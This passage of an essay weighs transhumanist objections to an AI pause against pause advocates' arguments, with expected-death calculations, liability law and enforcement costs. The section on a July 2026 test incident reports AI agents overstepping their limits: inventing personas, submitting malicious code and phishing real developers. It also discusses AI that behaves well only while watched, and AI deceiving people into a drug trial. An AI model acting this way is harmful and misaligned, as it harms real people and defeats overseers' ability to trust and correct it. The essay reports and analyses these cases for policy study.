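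Wood expects the foundation to reach its goal by the end of 2030, more likely in a third project than in the second. In one possible scenario, affordable treatments would make people with a biological age of 60 or more at least five years biologically younger by 2035 and at least ten by 2040.

These dates look optimistic. Wood has an interest in the project and appeals for donations in his article. He admits that results in mice won't transfer easily to people. Teslo's account of clinical trials makes 2035 look especially early, unless regulators agree to accept signs of biological age in place of evidence that people live longer. In summarizing the pessimists' case, Wood also acknowledges that eating less, which researchers have studied since the 1930s, is still the best way to lengthen the lives of normal middle-aged mice.

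Wood's reply to the critics can be good even if his dates are wrong. If a cure for ageing mainly needs experiments on combinations of treatments, a pause on training larger LLMs would delay it very little, and funding those experiments in mice would save more lives than avoiding the pause. If ageing is too complicated for people to treat without much stronger AI, p goes up and so does the harm from waiting. Wood wants the mouse experiments to go ahead alongside AI regulation, research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), and selective pauses in AI development.

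## Inaction as a risk: weighing delay against extinction

People tend to regard waiting as the safe choice, so they easily overlook the harm a pause could do. The first of More's six objections to precaution is that its advocates expect the worst from going ahead and no disaster from holding back. In his 2004 text, he gave the example of an American campaign group that opposed pesticides because traces might cause cancer, apparently without considering that restricting pesticides would probably cause more cancer. He thought the risks of technological stagnation were "at least as real" as those of progress.

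### Did the signatories treat waiting as free?

The four questions in the Future of Life Institute's pause letter are all about the harm AI might do. The letter doesn't mention the harm that delay might do, such as to people who might die waiting for a treatment. But its signatories never claimed that delay was harmless, and they tried to limit the harm by exempting existing systems and most AI research.

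The signatories' standard of confidence for building stronger systems has the fault More describes. It is based only on the consequences of building, so it stays the same whether another year's wait would lead to no deaths or a million. They could have accounted for the harm of delay by proposing that developers resume once the expected harm from going ahead fell below the expected harm from waiting. Leaving out a small harm is forgivable in a one-page letter about a six-month pause, but the pause could have lasted much longer.

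The accusation about worst cases is weaker. The signatories asked for more confidence where a system's potential effects are larger, as is ordinary for severe risks. Yudkowsky does expect the worst case, but he argues for that forecast. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration but appear to favour building superintelligence eventually.

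### Disasters that AI might prevent

Waiting would be more dangerous if humanity needed AI to survive other threats. Goertzel wrote that AGI could engineer vaccines against bioweapons, shields against meteors and technologies to counter climate change. He thought people were at least as likely to die out without AGI as because of it. He gave no evidence for this comparison and admitted that it is very hard to weigh the two risks objectively.

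Even if he is right about the long run, a six-month pause adds only a little exposure to these dangers. Suppose other disasters have a 0.1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone, and AGI would prevent all of them. A pause that delays AGI by the full six months then adds 0.05 percentage points of extinction risk, or about 4 million expected deaths in a population of 8.2 billion. If it delays AGI by only 18 days, it adds about 0.005 points. People can develop vaccines and deflect asteroids without AGI, so the estimate should count only the extra protection AGI provides.

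Bostrom, the philosopher who co-founded what is now Humanity+, made a related argument about a longer delay in a 2023 interview with UnHerd. He would rather people developed advanced AI before any radical advances in biotechnology or nanotechnology, because AI could help with their dangers. If each of the three technologies has a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction and AI comes last, the total risk is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent. If AI comes first and removes the other two dangers, the total is 5 per cent. A six-month pause would rarely change the order in which these technologies arrive, but Yudkowsky's proposed halt could.

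AI may increase these dangers before it reduces them. Bostrom thinks that if death rates change dramatically around the time AGI becomes possible, they are more likely to rise than fall. For instance, AI systems slightly less capable than AGI could give more people the ability to make new bioweapons, while the medicines those systems help discover would still have to go through trials.

### The January 2026 debate

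More argued for urgency again on 9 January 2026, in an unmoderated online debate with Vita-More, Yudkowsky and Sandberg held by the Human+ AI Project. In *AI and Human Change*, Vita-More (2025) had invited members of a mailing list to watch the "four longtime friends" on Zoom in return for a donation. She complained that the debate about AGI had narrowed to total prohibition or unquestioned acceleration, and said she was not aiming for consensus. The invitation presented More as the advocate of the proactionary principle and Yudkowsky as the advocate of a global halt.

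Short commentaries preceded the discussion. Vita-More interviewed Kurzweil for one, Hudgins gave another, and a third came from Sadie Stock, a student whose father, Gregory, had taken part in the 2004 summit.

According to Mindplex, More said that AGI could help prevent ageing from making every living person extinct. On this view, ageing is already a catastrophe on the scale that Yudkowsky fears, but it kills people one by one. The comparison challenges the usual assumption that the present is safe and the future is dangerous. The argument assumes that AGI would deliver a treatment and that a long series of separate deaths is as bad as extinction.

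The participants also discussed "Moore's Law of Mad Science", a joke that the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. If that is roughly true, waiting exposes people to growing dangers from other technologies. But AI also lowers the required IQ, so both supporters and opponents of a pause can cite the joke.

### Are many deaths as bad as extinction?

For any one person, dying in an AI catastrophe is much the same as dying from another cause. Jones (2025), a Stanford economist, argues in a set of slides that each person dies from cancer or from AI, and only the total risk matters. A 1 per cent chance that AI kills everyone reduces a person's chance of survival by one percentage point, as does a 1 per cent chance of dying in an accident.

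The equivalence holds only if each victim's own loss is all that matters. When people die of old age, their children, friends and institutions carry on, and someone may still finish their work. After extinction, nobody is left to finish it and nobody else will be born. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) acknowledges that many people regard a 10 per cent chance of extinction as worse than the death of 10 per cent of the population, and that this could justify more caution than his model does.

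More's comparison therefore works best on a person-affecting view that counts only people now alive. This view is the most favourable to the transhumanists' case, so a pause that can be justified on it should be fairly easy to justify on most others.

### The break-even point for people now alive

A pause saves more lives than it costs if

reduction in the chance of extinction × number of people alive > lives lost to the delay

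With 8.2 billion people alive, a pause that leads to 23.7 million deaths is expected to save as many lives as it loses if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 0.29 percentage points (23.7 million ÷ 8.2 billion). The table applies the same calculation to several of the estimates of lost lives from the discussion of opportunity cost.

| Delay | Lives lost | Reduction needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
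| Six months, all carried over to a perfect cure | 23.7 million | 0.29 points |
| Six months, 10% carried over, half the deaths preventable | 1.2 million | 0.015 points |
| Six months, 1% carried over, half the deaths preventable | 119,000 | 0.0015 points |
| Thirty years, all carried over, half the deaths preventable | 700 million | 8.5 points |

Whether a pause could achieve such a reduction depends on the initial risk. If AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction, the figure Bach mentioned, a pause in the first row has to remove about 3 per cent of that risk to break even. If the chance is 0.4 per cent, it has to remove almost three-quarters of the risk. A thirty-year halt could not break even at 0.4 per cent, because it would need to reduce the risk by 8.5 percentage points.

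It also depends on how quickly safety research makes progress. Suppose the risk starts at 10 per cent, and a year of research during a pause removes a tenth of whatever risk remains. Six months would then lower it by about 0.5 points, enough for every six-month row in the table. If a year of research removes only a hundredth, six months lowers the risk by 0.05 points, which is too little for the first row but more than three times the reduction required in the second. If researchers can't learn much about dangerous systems until somebody builds them, the reduction could be close to zero.

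This calculation omits several things, including the number of years each person loses. If a cure would give people centuries of extra life, someone who dies just before it arrives loses about as much as someone who dies in an AI catastrophe, so comparing the number of deaths is fair. If it would add only ten years, someone who dies just before it arrives loses those ten, while the average person would lose about 50 to extinction, the 40 that Bostrom assumes they have left plus the ten from the cure. The threshold in the first row then falls to (23.7 million × 10) ÷ (8.2 billion × 50), or about 0.06 points.

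Other dangers raise the threshold. In the earlier example, six more months without AGI's protection would add 0.05 points, bringing the threshold in the first row to 0.34. But a pause might also prevent AI disasters that kill many people without killing everyone, and the calculation leaves out that benefit.

The biggest omission is whether a pause would lower the risk at all. A pause could even raise the risk, for example if less careful developers kept working while others stopped. In that case the pause would fail however few deaths the delay caused.

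### Bostrom's surgery

Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The patient may die on the operating table, but will certainly die without treatment. Bostrom rejects the comparison to Russian roulette because someone who declines to play stays healthy. About 170,000 people die every day from all causes, and he treats those deaths as the risk of leaving the disease untreated.

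His simplest model has two options, to launch superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, they keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and so live for about 1,400 years. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, where *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, so *x* must be below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the threshold is 1 − 40/60, or about 33 per cent.

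These figures are relevant to a permanent ban but not to a pause, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait. He assumes that safety research lowers the danger at a steady rate. The best waiting time is then

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the chance of catastrophe today, *r* is the rate at which research lowers it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, people should launch at once. When research removes a tenth of the risk each year, the best wait is zero at a starting risk of 5 per cent, about eight months at 20 per cent, and a little over nine years at 50 per cent. Very slow progress can also favour an early launch, because waiting then buys little safety.

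Bostrom's model exaggerates the harm of short delays. It gives everyone the same constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, which produces the right average lifespan but far too many deaths in the first few years. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.76 per cent of the population. In the example with a starting risk of 20 per cent, a realistic death rate would lengthen the best wait under Bostrom's own approach from months to years.

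In a later version of the model, Bostrom separates the years before AGI becomes possible from those after. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of AGI, because they can then test that system and use it to help with the research. He argues that a pause of months or a few years is often best at that point, while speeding up beforehand may be worthwhile. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". By this reasoning, the signatories asked for their pause too early, since nobody in 2023 had an AGI to study. Bostrom also warns that if an early pause achieves nothing, people may refuse a later one that they need.

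Olle Haggstrom, a mathematical statistician who signed the pause letter, finds Bostrom's paper reckless. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and ignores what people want. He thinks that if ordinary people were asked whether they would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years, most would find the question absurd. He also argues that nobody should take such a gamble on humanity's behalf without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

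The consent objection is a good one against any company that decides alone to build superintelligence, but a delay also imposes a risk on people who haven't agreed to it. Bostrom points out that old and sick people have more reason to want an early launch than young and healthy ones, because many of them won't live to see a late one. A vote could settle whose interests prevail, but people on the losing side might still die as a result.

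Bostrom doesn't present *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as his final view. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but thought it worth investigating as one part of a more complicated ethics.

### When future generations count

Bostrom (2003) had reached a very different conclusion about delay two decades earlier. *Astronomical Waste* estimated how many people could live in the galaxies near our own if humanity settled them. Even without simulated minds, every second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom still argued that anyone who wants as many good lives as possible should put reducing the risk of extinction ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay wastes only a tiny fraction of what they offer, while extinction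 wastes all of it. One per cent of a billion years is 10 million years, so lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of at least that long.

At this rate, a six-month pause needs to lower the risk by only one twenty-millionth of a percentage point to break even. That is almost six million times smaller than the 0.29 points in the first row of the table. Someone who counts future generations this way can accept every figure the transhumanists give for deaths from ageing and still want the pause.

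Bostrom's reasoning has changed less than Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) suggests when it calls his new paper a striking evolution in his thinking. In 2003 he wrote that someone who cares only about existing people has to balance the risk of extinction against the risk of dying of old age, and should put more emphasis on speed. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of his 2014 book, contains the same point. His 2026 paper works out the consequences for existing people and leaves future people for another occasion.

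Counting future generations does not favour every restriction, because a civilisation that never builds AGI might also lose most of its potential. In the UnHerd interview, Bostrom said that people might become so afraid of AI that they never build it. He thought this outcome unlikely but tragic, though he still considered people too little concerned about AI at the time. If a permanent ban would be nearly as bad as extinction, a pause that lowers the risk of extinction by 0.3 percentage points but has a 0.5 per cent chance of becoming permanent does more harm than good. This comparison slightly overstates the case against a pause, because later generations could lift a ban but not undo extinction.

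Bostrom describes how a short pause could become permanent without anyone intending it. Like a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps putting it off, the people in charge may prefer to wait a little longer each time the date for launching AGI arrives. The letter's open-ended pause carried this risk. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, unless a single developer or an international body controlled the decision.

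### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Jones asks how much existential risk a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. His answer depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. In his first model, AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone, a figure he says he made up. If each doubling of income is worth the same to people, they should use the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one in three chance of extinction. If extra income loses its value somewhat faster, as economists often assume, they should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4 per cent risk. If the risk is 2 per cent a year, they should not use it at all.

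The results change considerably if AI improves medicine. In his second model, society faces a single risk of extinction when it adopts AI. Under the more cautious assumption about income, 10 per cent growth alone justifies a risk of up to 4.9 per cent. If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years instead of 100, the limit rises to 29 per cent, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. This supports the transhumanists' decision to emphasise longer lives over growth, provided AI can deliver them.

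Jones also finds that if AI only makes people richer, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as society gives more weight to future generations. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk instead rises above 90 per cent, because every later generation gets the longer lives too. The apparent conflict with *Astronomical Waste* arises because Jones compares adopting AI with never adopting it, whereas Bostrom compares adopting it now with adopting it later, when future generations would still get nearly all the benefit.

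For that reason, Jones's high limits are an argument against a permanent ban but have very little bearing on a six-month pause. Jones himself notes that it may be best to delay AI until the risk is lower. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to include pauses. After finding an error in the code, Houlden published a correction in August 2025 showing that some pause is best in certain cases.

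In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to the average American, so lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be worth about $10,000 per person. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1 per cent of national income each year on reducing AI risk is justified even if future generations are given no weight. Someone who follows More's principle could prefer such spending to a pause, because funding safety research needn't delay any cures.

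### How much of the charge holds up

More is right that the letter's standard of confidence gives no weight to what people lose while they wait. A signatory could add an estimate of these losses, but for a six-month pause it would probably not change the conclusion. Even if every day of the pause delayed a perfect cure for ageing by a day, the signatories would have to show a reduction in risk of only about 0.29 percentage points. Under less extreme assumptions, the required reduction would be far smaller. Yudkowsky's halt is harder to justify. If only people now alive count, the initial risk must be large and the halt must remove much of it, and the longer the halt lasts, the more deaths he has to justify.

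Goertzel and Bach counted the people who die while AGI is delayed, but never estimated how many a pause might save by making extinction less likely.

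## Trial and error, liability and harms that cannot be undone

More also objects to precaution because it stops people from finding out what is wrong with a technology. In a passage of his June 2023 essay that Wood quotes, he argued that precautionary regulation forbids trial and error, and so reduces learning as well as benefits, and complained that it treats innovations as "guilty until proven innocent". If he is right, a pause might not make AI safer, because developers would finish it knowing little more about stronger models than when it began.

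### Learning by release

The argument is older than the dispute over AI. In the July 2005 version of his principle, More wrote that being proactive includes "learning by acting" as well as thinking ahead. He wanted people to deal with a technology's bad effects through compensation and repair instead of prohibition. For an AI model, the process would go roughly like this:

1. A company releases the model, and people use it in ways its developers never thought of.
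2. Something goes wrong, and somebody notices.
3. A court or an insurer makes whoever was responsible pay.
4. The company repairs or withdraws the model, and its competitors change theirs to avoid paying too.

Bailey made a similar case in *Reason*, based on how badly people predict disasters. Bertrand Russell said in 1963 that the odds were about three to one against humanity surviving the century, and in 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Bailey thought the signatories were in effect demanding "nearly perfect foresight" by requiring so much confidence. He preferred the approach of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wanted to release weaker systems first to minimise "one shot to get it right" situations. He also agreed with Hanson that it was too early to design controls for failures nobody had seen.

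The failed prophecies are weaker evidence than they look. Nobody would be around to record a correct prediction of extinction, so any list of past predictions of extinction contains only wrong ones. Poor foresight is also a reason to doubt predictions that a new system will be safe. Altman's remark is more useful, but it implies that some situations allow only one attempt.

The argument also has limited force against the letter itself. The pause would have left GPT-4 on the market, where people could keep learning from its failures, and would only have delayed learning from stronger models. Yudkowsky's proposed halt would have delayed that learning for decades.

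### What the critics wanted instead

More proposed to hold the creators and users of AI accountable through existing law. His list includes liability with product recall, common-law remedies, property and contract law (clarified where necessary), insurance, and other ways of compensating people for accidents. Insurance can discourage carelessness before anything goes wrong, because an insurer can charge a careless developer more. He opposed a central Department of AI, partly because he expected the industry to capture it. Writing about nanotechnology in 2006, More had also suggested industry standards, self-regulation, published score cards and pressure from ethical investment funds.

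More told Wood that he did not want speed without safety measures, and that if he had, he would have asked for AI companies to be exempt from liability. He also said his suggestions were compatible with Wood's, which were to investigate how AI could fail disastrously, study where past regulation had worked or gone wrong, and look for aspects of AI that have no precedent.

The other critics' alternatives have little to do with liability:

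- **Goertzel** wanted open, decentralised and democratically governed AGI to overtake the big companies' LLMs. It would run on computer networks with no central owner, controller or regulator, and would pick up human values by working with people in education, medicine and the arts. He admitted that decentralisation can also foster "chaos, destruction and foolishness".
- **Kurzweil** wanted a more tailored approach. Kurzweil (2023), in *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*, mentioned his part in drawing up the Asilomar AI Principles, a set of ethical guidelines from 2017, but named no specific measures. He also called the criterion "more powerful than GPT-4" too vague to be practical.
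- **Vita-More** argued in the January 2026 debate for "bilateral alignment", in which people give some weight to an AI's preferences instead of keeping it on a chain. According to Stellar Moments, she compared this to trade, where people stop dealing with someone who takes every dime on the table.

Goertzel's plan fits badly with More's. If a model runs on a network that nobody owns, an injured person may have nobody to sue, and no company can recall the model. Vita-More's comparison works as long as people can offer or withhold something useful to the AI, but a superintelligence might not need to trade with anyone.

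### What liability can and cannot do

More's proposal is the most concrete of these, and lawyers have examined a similar one. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains how American tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, already applies to AI developers. Everyone has a duty to take reasonable care not to injure others or damage their property. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, researchers test a model by asking it to write a computer worm, which escapes and damages millions of machines. Their company may have to pay if it was careless. People who carry out abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, are liable even if they took every care, but courts rarely add to the list of such activities.

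van der Merwe and colleagues share some of More's reasons for liking liability. Courts judge each case after the facts are known, so the law can adapt to technology that changes faster than regulators can write rules. Courts also tend to treat a breach of industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. The voluntary standards that More recommended in 2006 could therefore have real legal consequences.

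Still, they would probably choose regulation over tort law if they could have only one. If a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which company's. Years or even decades can pass between a claim and a final judgment, by which time the model will be long out of date. Most cases also end in a settlement, which sets no precedent.

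Liability works worst for the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so a precaution that removed the danger would be worth up to that much to society. If the company has $500 billion, its expected loss is at most a thousandth of that, or $500 million, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on the precaution. Insurance raises the limit somewhat, but insurers can run out of money too. If the damage is human extinction, nobody can sue, and the company's expected liability is zero.

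Courts could partly solve this by charging companies more for near misses. An article in Noema describes a hypothetical AI system that manipulates people into joining a risky drug trial, where some suffer terrible side effects. Their lawsuit concerns a limited harm, but it shows that the system deceives people against its makers' wishes. If 100 such cases occur for every $10 trillion catastrophe, a court could add $100 billion in punitive damages in each case. The company could pay that, and with a 1 in 10 chance of a near miss, its expected loss would be $10 billion, the full expected harm from the catastrophe. But nobody knows the true ratio, and a system that understood its situation better might behave well until it could do serious damage, leaving no near misses to punish.

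### Harm and ruin

Wood accepts More's argument for most failures. When a failure is local and causes only "harm", he sees merit in letting it happen and learning from it. But he wants "a different mentality" for "ruin", a failure with a global outcome. People have to survive a failure to notice it, assign blame and correct the next model.

Trial and error can also reduce the risk of ruin if people learn enough from smaller failures. Suppose each new generation of AI starts with a 1 per cent chance of ending in ruin. If developers learn nothing, the chance of ruin within 50 generations is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. If the lessons of each generation halve the risk from the next, the total is only about 2 per cent. If they remove a twentieth of the risk each time, it is about 17 per cent. These figures are invented, and more powerful systems may well bring new risks faster than developers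 can remove the old ones. But people can reasonably want more trials if they expect lessons to carry over well, or fewer if they don't.

More's principle gives irreversible harms priority over transient ones, but in the 2005 text this priority applies to choosing among measures for dealing with side effects. For example, it could help a regulator choose between a recall system and compulsory insurance. Whether to restrict the technology at all depends on the clause about significant probability and severity.

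That clause contains something close to Wood's distinction. Under it, decision makers discount harms that people could adapt to, so they might heavily discount a flood of fake news but would not discount extinction, which nobody could adapt to. However, possible ruin still has to meet the same standard of probability as an ordinary injury, even though people can correct their mistakes only after the injury. To meet Wood's objection, More could lower the required probability for harms that would end all further learning. This would be a fairly small change to his principle, since he accepts that people should sometimes be cautious.

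### Does experience with weaker AI carry over?

Yudkowsky thinks the lessons will carry over too poorly to rely on. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (May 2026), he compared building artificial superintelligence (ASI) to launching a space probe, which engineers can't fix by hand. NASA's engineers designed the Viking 1 Mars lander to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982, an update meant to protect its battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, and the lander could never receive another update. Product recall has the same weakness, since a company can withdraw a model only while it still controls the model.

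Yudkowsky also argues that an experiment's safety makes it different from the dangerous case. People can learn only from tests that don't kill everyone, so they have to test AIs that couldn't do so. An AI that reasons correctly will know that it can't yet win, and may behave well for that reason. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion, when a thief can work out that ten dollars isn't worth stealing.

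Yudkowsky doesn't deny that people can learn from weaker systems. NASA's experience and testing got another probe, the Mars Observer, to within three days of Mars orbit before NASA lost contact. One commenter on the essay replied that most of the researchers Yudkowsky criticises already accept that there will be a first critical attempt. The commenter thought they disagree with him about how much earlier lessons transfer, which depends on details that the essay can't settle. This criticism is fair, because Yudkowsky shows that some important conditions will change, but not that the lessons will be nearly useless.

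Sandberg took a position between More and Yudkowsky in the January 2026 debate. According to Stellar Moments, he thinks that messy AI systems with unclear, changeable goals resemble human brains. In his view, nobody could prove such systems perfectly safe, but the approximate safety of his layered safeguards might be good enough. He placed AI somewhere between nuclear weapons, which need control from above, and computer viruses, which antivirus companies and friendly hackers keep in check without a central authority. Mindplex describes a similar idea from the debate, a "technological immune system" that would include vaccines against engineered diseases and "lawyer bots" against AI risks.

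Computer viruses are about the best case for trial and error, because defenders learn from every outbreak and no outbreak has killed everyone. Yudkowsky doubts that superintelligence will be like that. He compared research into the inner workings of AI to playing a game against an alien whose mind you have learned to read, but who is smarter than you and still getting smarter. A safeguard that works on today's systems may fail on later ones. Sandberg's approach therefore looks good for hacking, fraud and accidents, where people can repair a broken layer before the next attack, but it is much less reassuring for a superintelligence, because they might not get the chance.

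### The July 2026 incident

A recent failure is an example of this kind of learning. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models to find risks before they reach the public. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which the institute gave AI agents access to the open internet and switched off some of their safety filters. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers. Willison (2026) quotes the technical report, in which investigators counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges, all between 25 and 28 July.

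One agent used Claude Mythos 5, an invitation-only Anthropic model. The Record reported that the agent invented online personas, submitted malicious code to a real software project and sent phishing emails to real developers. The developer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

The testers had not expected behaviour this severe. They also learned that they had set up the tasks incorrectly, with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive approaches. They told Cyber Daily that it had previously been unclear whether models with alignment training needed explicit instructions not to manipulate people. AISI is now adding real-time monitoring and finer control over network access, and it has searched about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behaviour.

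This supports More and Bailey up to a point. The testers found a problem they had not predicted, which was possible only because somebody had trained the model. But liability played little part. The attacks caused no known damage, so there was hardly anything to sue over, and a government institute found and published the fault. The lessons also spread slowly. On 21 July, four days before AISI's incident began, OpenAI had disclosed one that AISI considered comparable. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions three more, which the company reported on 30 July, in which Claude models got into real computer systems because of a misconfigured test environment.

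In October AISI published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Mythos 5 attacked the software project and draws broader lessons. Developers can use such lessons to train later models and then rerun the test. But a model that passes may be safer, or it may only behave better when it suspects someone is watching. Yudkowsky worries about the second possibility, which better results on the same test can't rule out.

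The incident is good evidence that people can detect and correct the failures of current agents, at least when they are monitoring those agents. It provides almost no evidence about irreversible harm, because these agents couldn't stop anyone from refusing their code or shutting them down, whereas a superintelligence might be able to.

### Liability as common ground

The two sides agree about liability more than their dispute over the pause suggests. The Future of Life Institute's letter called for liability for harm caused by AI, and the institute has since drafted a model bill for American states. Its *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (July 2026) summarises the bill, which would cover general-purpose models that were trained with 10²⁶ computing operations and could cause death, serious injury or disruption to critical infrastructure if nobody controlled them.

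The bill would settle whether such a model is a product, which courts have left open. If it is, an injured person can argue that the model itself was defective. According to an article in Lawfare, this is more promising than examining developers' practices, which outsiders often can't see. Courts would look at how well people could control the model, what safety and security measures it had, and how rigorously the developer tested it before release. A developer could not defend itself by saying that the model had acted on its own. Developers, distributors and deployers could be jointly liable, so a victim could claim the whole sum from one of them even if another had no money.

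The institute promotes the bill as a way to make AI safer "without creating additional regulation", which is close to More's own view. He might object, though, to the provision that would void contracts in which a developer passes its liability on to other businesses, because he wanted contract law to be one of the main ways of holding people accountable. The institute wants this provision because the smaller companies that sign these contracts can rarely test or repair the underlying model. It also wants liability in addition to a prohibition on superintelligence, while More proposed liability as an alternative to central control.

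## The costs of enforcing a pause

Max More prefers liability to central control partly because he thinks enforcement itself does harm. Under his principle, this direct harm counts against a restriction just as lost benefits do, and most of the critics' practical objections concern it. The amount of harm differs greatly between the proposals. A handful of companies could observe a six-month pause without police or inspectors, whereas a worldwide ban would need both for decades.

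### A limit nobody could measure

Kurzweil complained in his May 2023 statement that the criterion "more powerful than GPT-4" was too vague to be practical. The complaint was fair, because "powerful" could refer to test scores, the range of tasks a model can do, or the damage it could cause, and a laboratory can't respect a limit it can't measure. But five weeks before Kurzweil published, the Future of Life Institute's staff had suggested a cap on training computation, which engineers can measure. Someone would still have had to choose the number, since OpenAI had not revealed how much computation GPT-4 took.

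A fixed cap also becomes less strict over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. Matthew Barnett, who argued against a long pause in a 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, cited a very uncertain estimate that the computation needed in computer vision halves about every nine months. If LLMs improved at that rate, a model trained at the cap after six months would be as good as one trained with about 1.6 times as much computation at the start of the pause. After three years, the factor would be 16. A fixed cap would therefore have been good enough for a six-month pause, but over decades officials would have to keep lowering it, as Yudkowsky proposed, and decide each time how far.

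### Falling behind

Kurzweil also warned that those who agreed to a pause might fall far behind companies or nations that didn't. Goertzel thought China could fairly easily overtake the United States in large language models and would use its best AI for military purposes and espionage. He quoted the programmer Eric Raymond, who predicted that competition for power would push AI past any dangerous threshold anyway. In Raymond's view, a moratorium would only hide the work from the public and leave the strongest AIs with "the most secretive and paranoid of power-seekers".

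According to Cannon, Max More expected China and Russia to ignore a moratorium and perhaps exploit it. He suggested that companies keep some of their research confidential so that bad actors couldn't catch up too quickly. This is hard to reconcile with Goertzel's proposal to develop AI in the open.

The signatories asked for a verifiable pause that included every key actor, so nobody would fall behind if all of them complied. The objection therefore depends on some of them refusing or cheating. That's plausible, but Goertzel's other views make it less alarming. If he is right that LLMs can't become AGI and are about as threatening as Reddit, a Chinese lead in them would hurt American companies and help Chinese spies, but it wouldn't decide who controls AGI.

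The loss from a one-sided pause depends on the size of the lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's November 2026 statement that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-month pause that only Americans observed would use up at least half of that lead, and possibly all of it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that the United States has other ways to slow China down. Neither point would justify a thirty-year halt without China, because no lead is that long.

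Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) presents laboratories' choice between racing and slowing down as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each laboratory values racing alone at 4, a joint slowdown at 3, a joint race at 2 and slowing down alone at 1. Each does better by racing, whether its rival slows down (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 1), so both race and get 2 when they could have had 3. Only a penalty for racing would make slowing down the better choice.

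If the laboratories fear that the winner of a race may lose control of its own AI, racing alone might be worth only 2 to them, and each would prefer to slow down as long as the other does. Verification would then be enough to sustain a pause, without any penalty. Whether a pause needs force therefore depends partly on how dangerous the developers think AI is.

Many employees of frontier AI companies now want a way to verify a slowdown. In July 2026, 1,386 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. They agreed with the critics that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. *Pacing the Frontier* also says that the world still lacks the technical and governance tools to slow the whole frontier. The verifiable pause proposed in 2023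 would therefore have been hard to verify.

### The jump afterwards

According to Cannon, More also objected that a moratorium could create a hardware overhang. Companies would keep buying chips during the pause and could use them all at once when it ended. Capabilities would then jump instead of climbing steadily, and More thought steady progress might be safer.

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made the same objection central to *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), her contribution to the forum debate. She thinks almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from sudden jumps, because they give people little chance to notice and correct mistakes. She also expected a pause to send alignment research into another "winter", in which false speculations would become orthodoxy because nobody could test them. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, she argued, researchers had nothing like a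 general intelligence to study, and their theories achieved little. This seems too pessimistic about the pause the letter proposed, because researchers could still have studied GPT-4, a far better subject than anything they had before 2020.

A longer pause would create a larger overhang. Barnett wrote that the price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. At that rate, a dollar would buy 12 to 19 per cent more computation after six months and about 1,000 to 33,000 times as much after thirty years. Spending on chips also grows, but a company that doubles its stock every year would have 41 per cent more after six months, which is still a modest jump. Yudkowsky's plan would limit the stock of chips by closing large clusters, but a thirty-year ban would have to end very carefully if chip technology kept improving.

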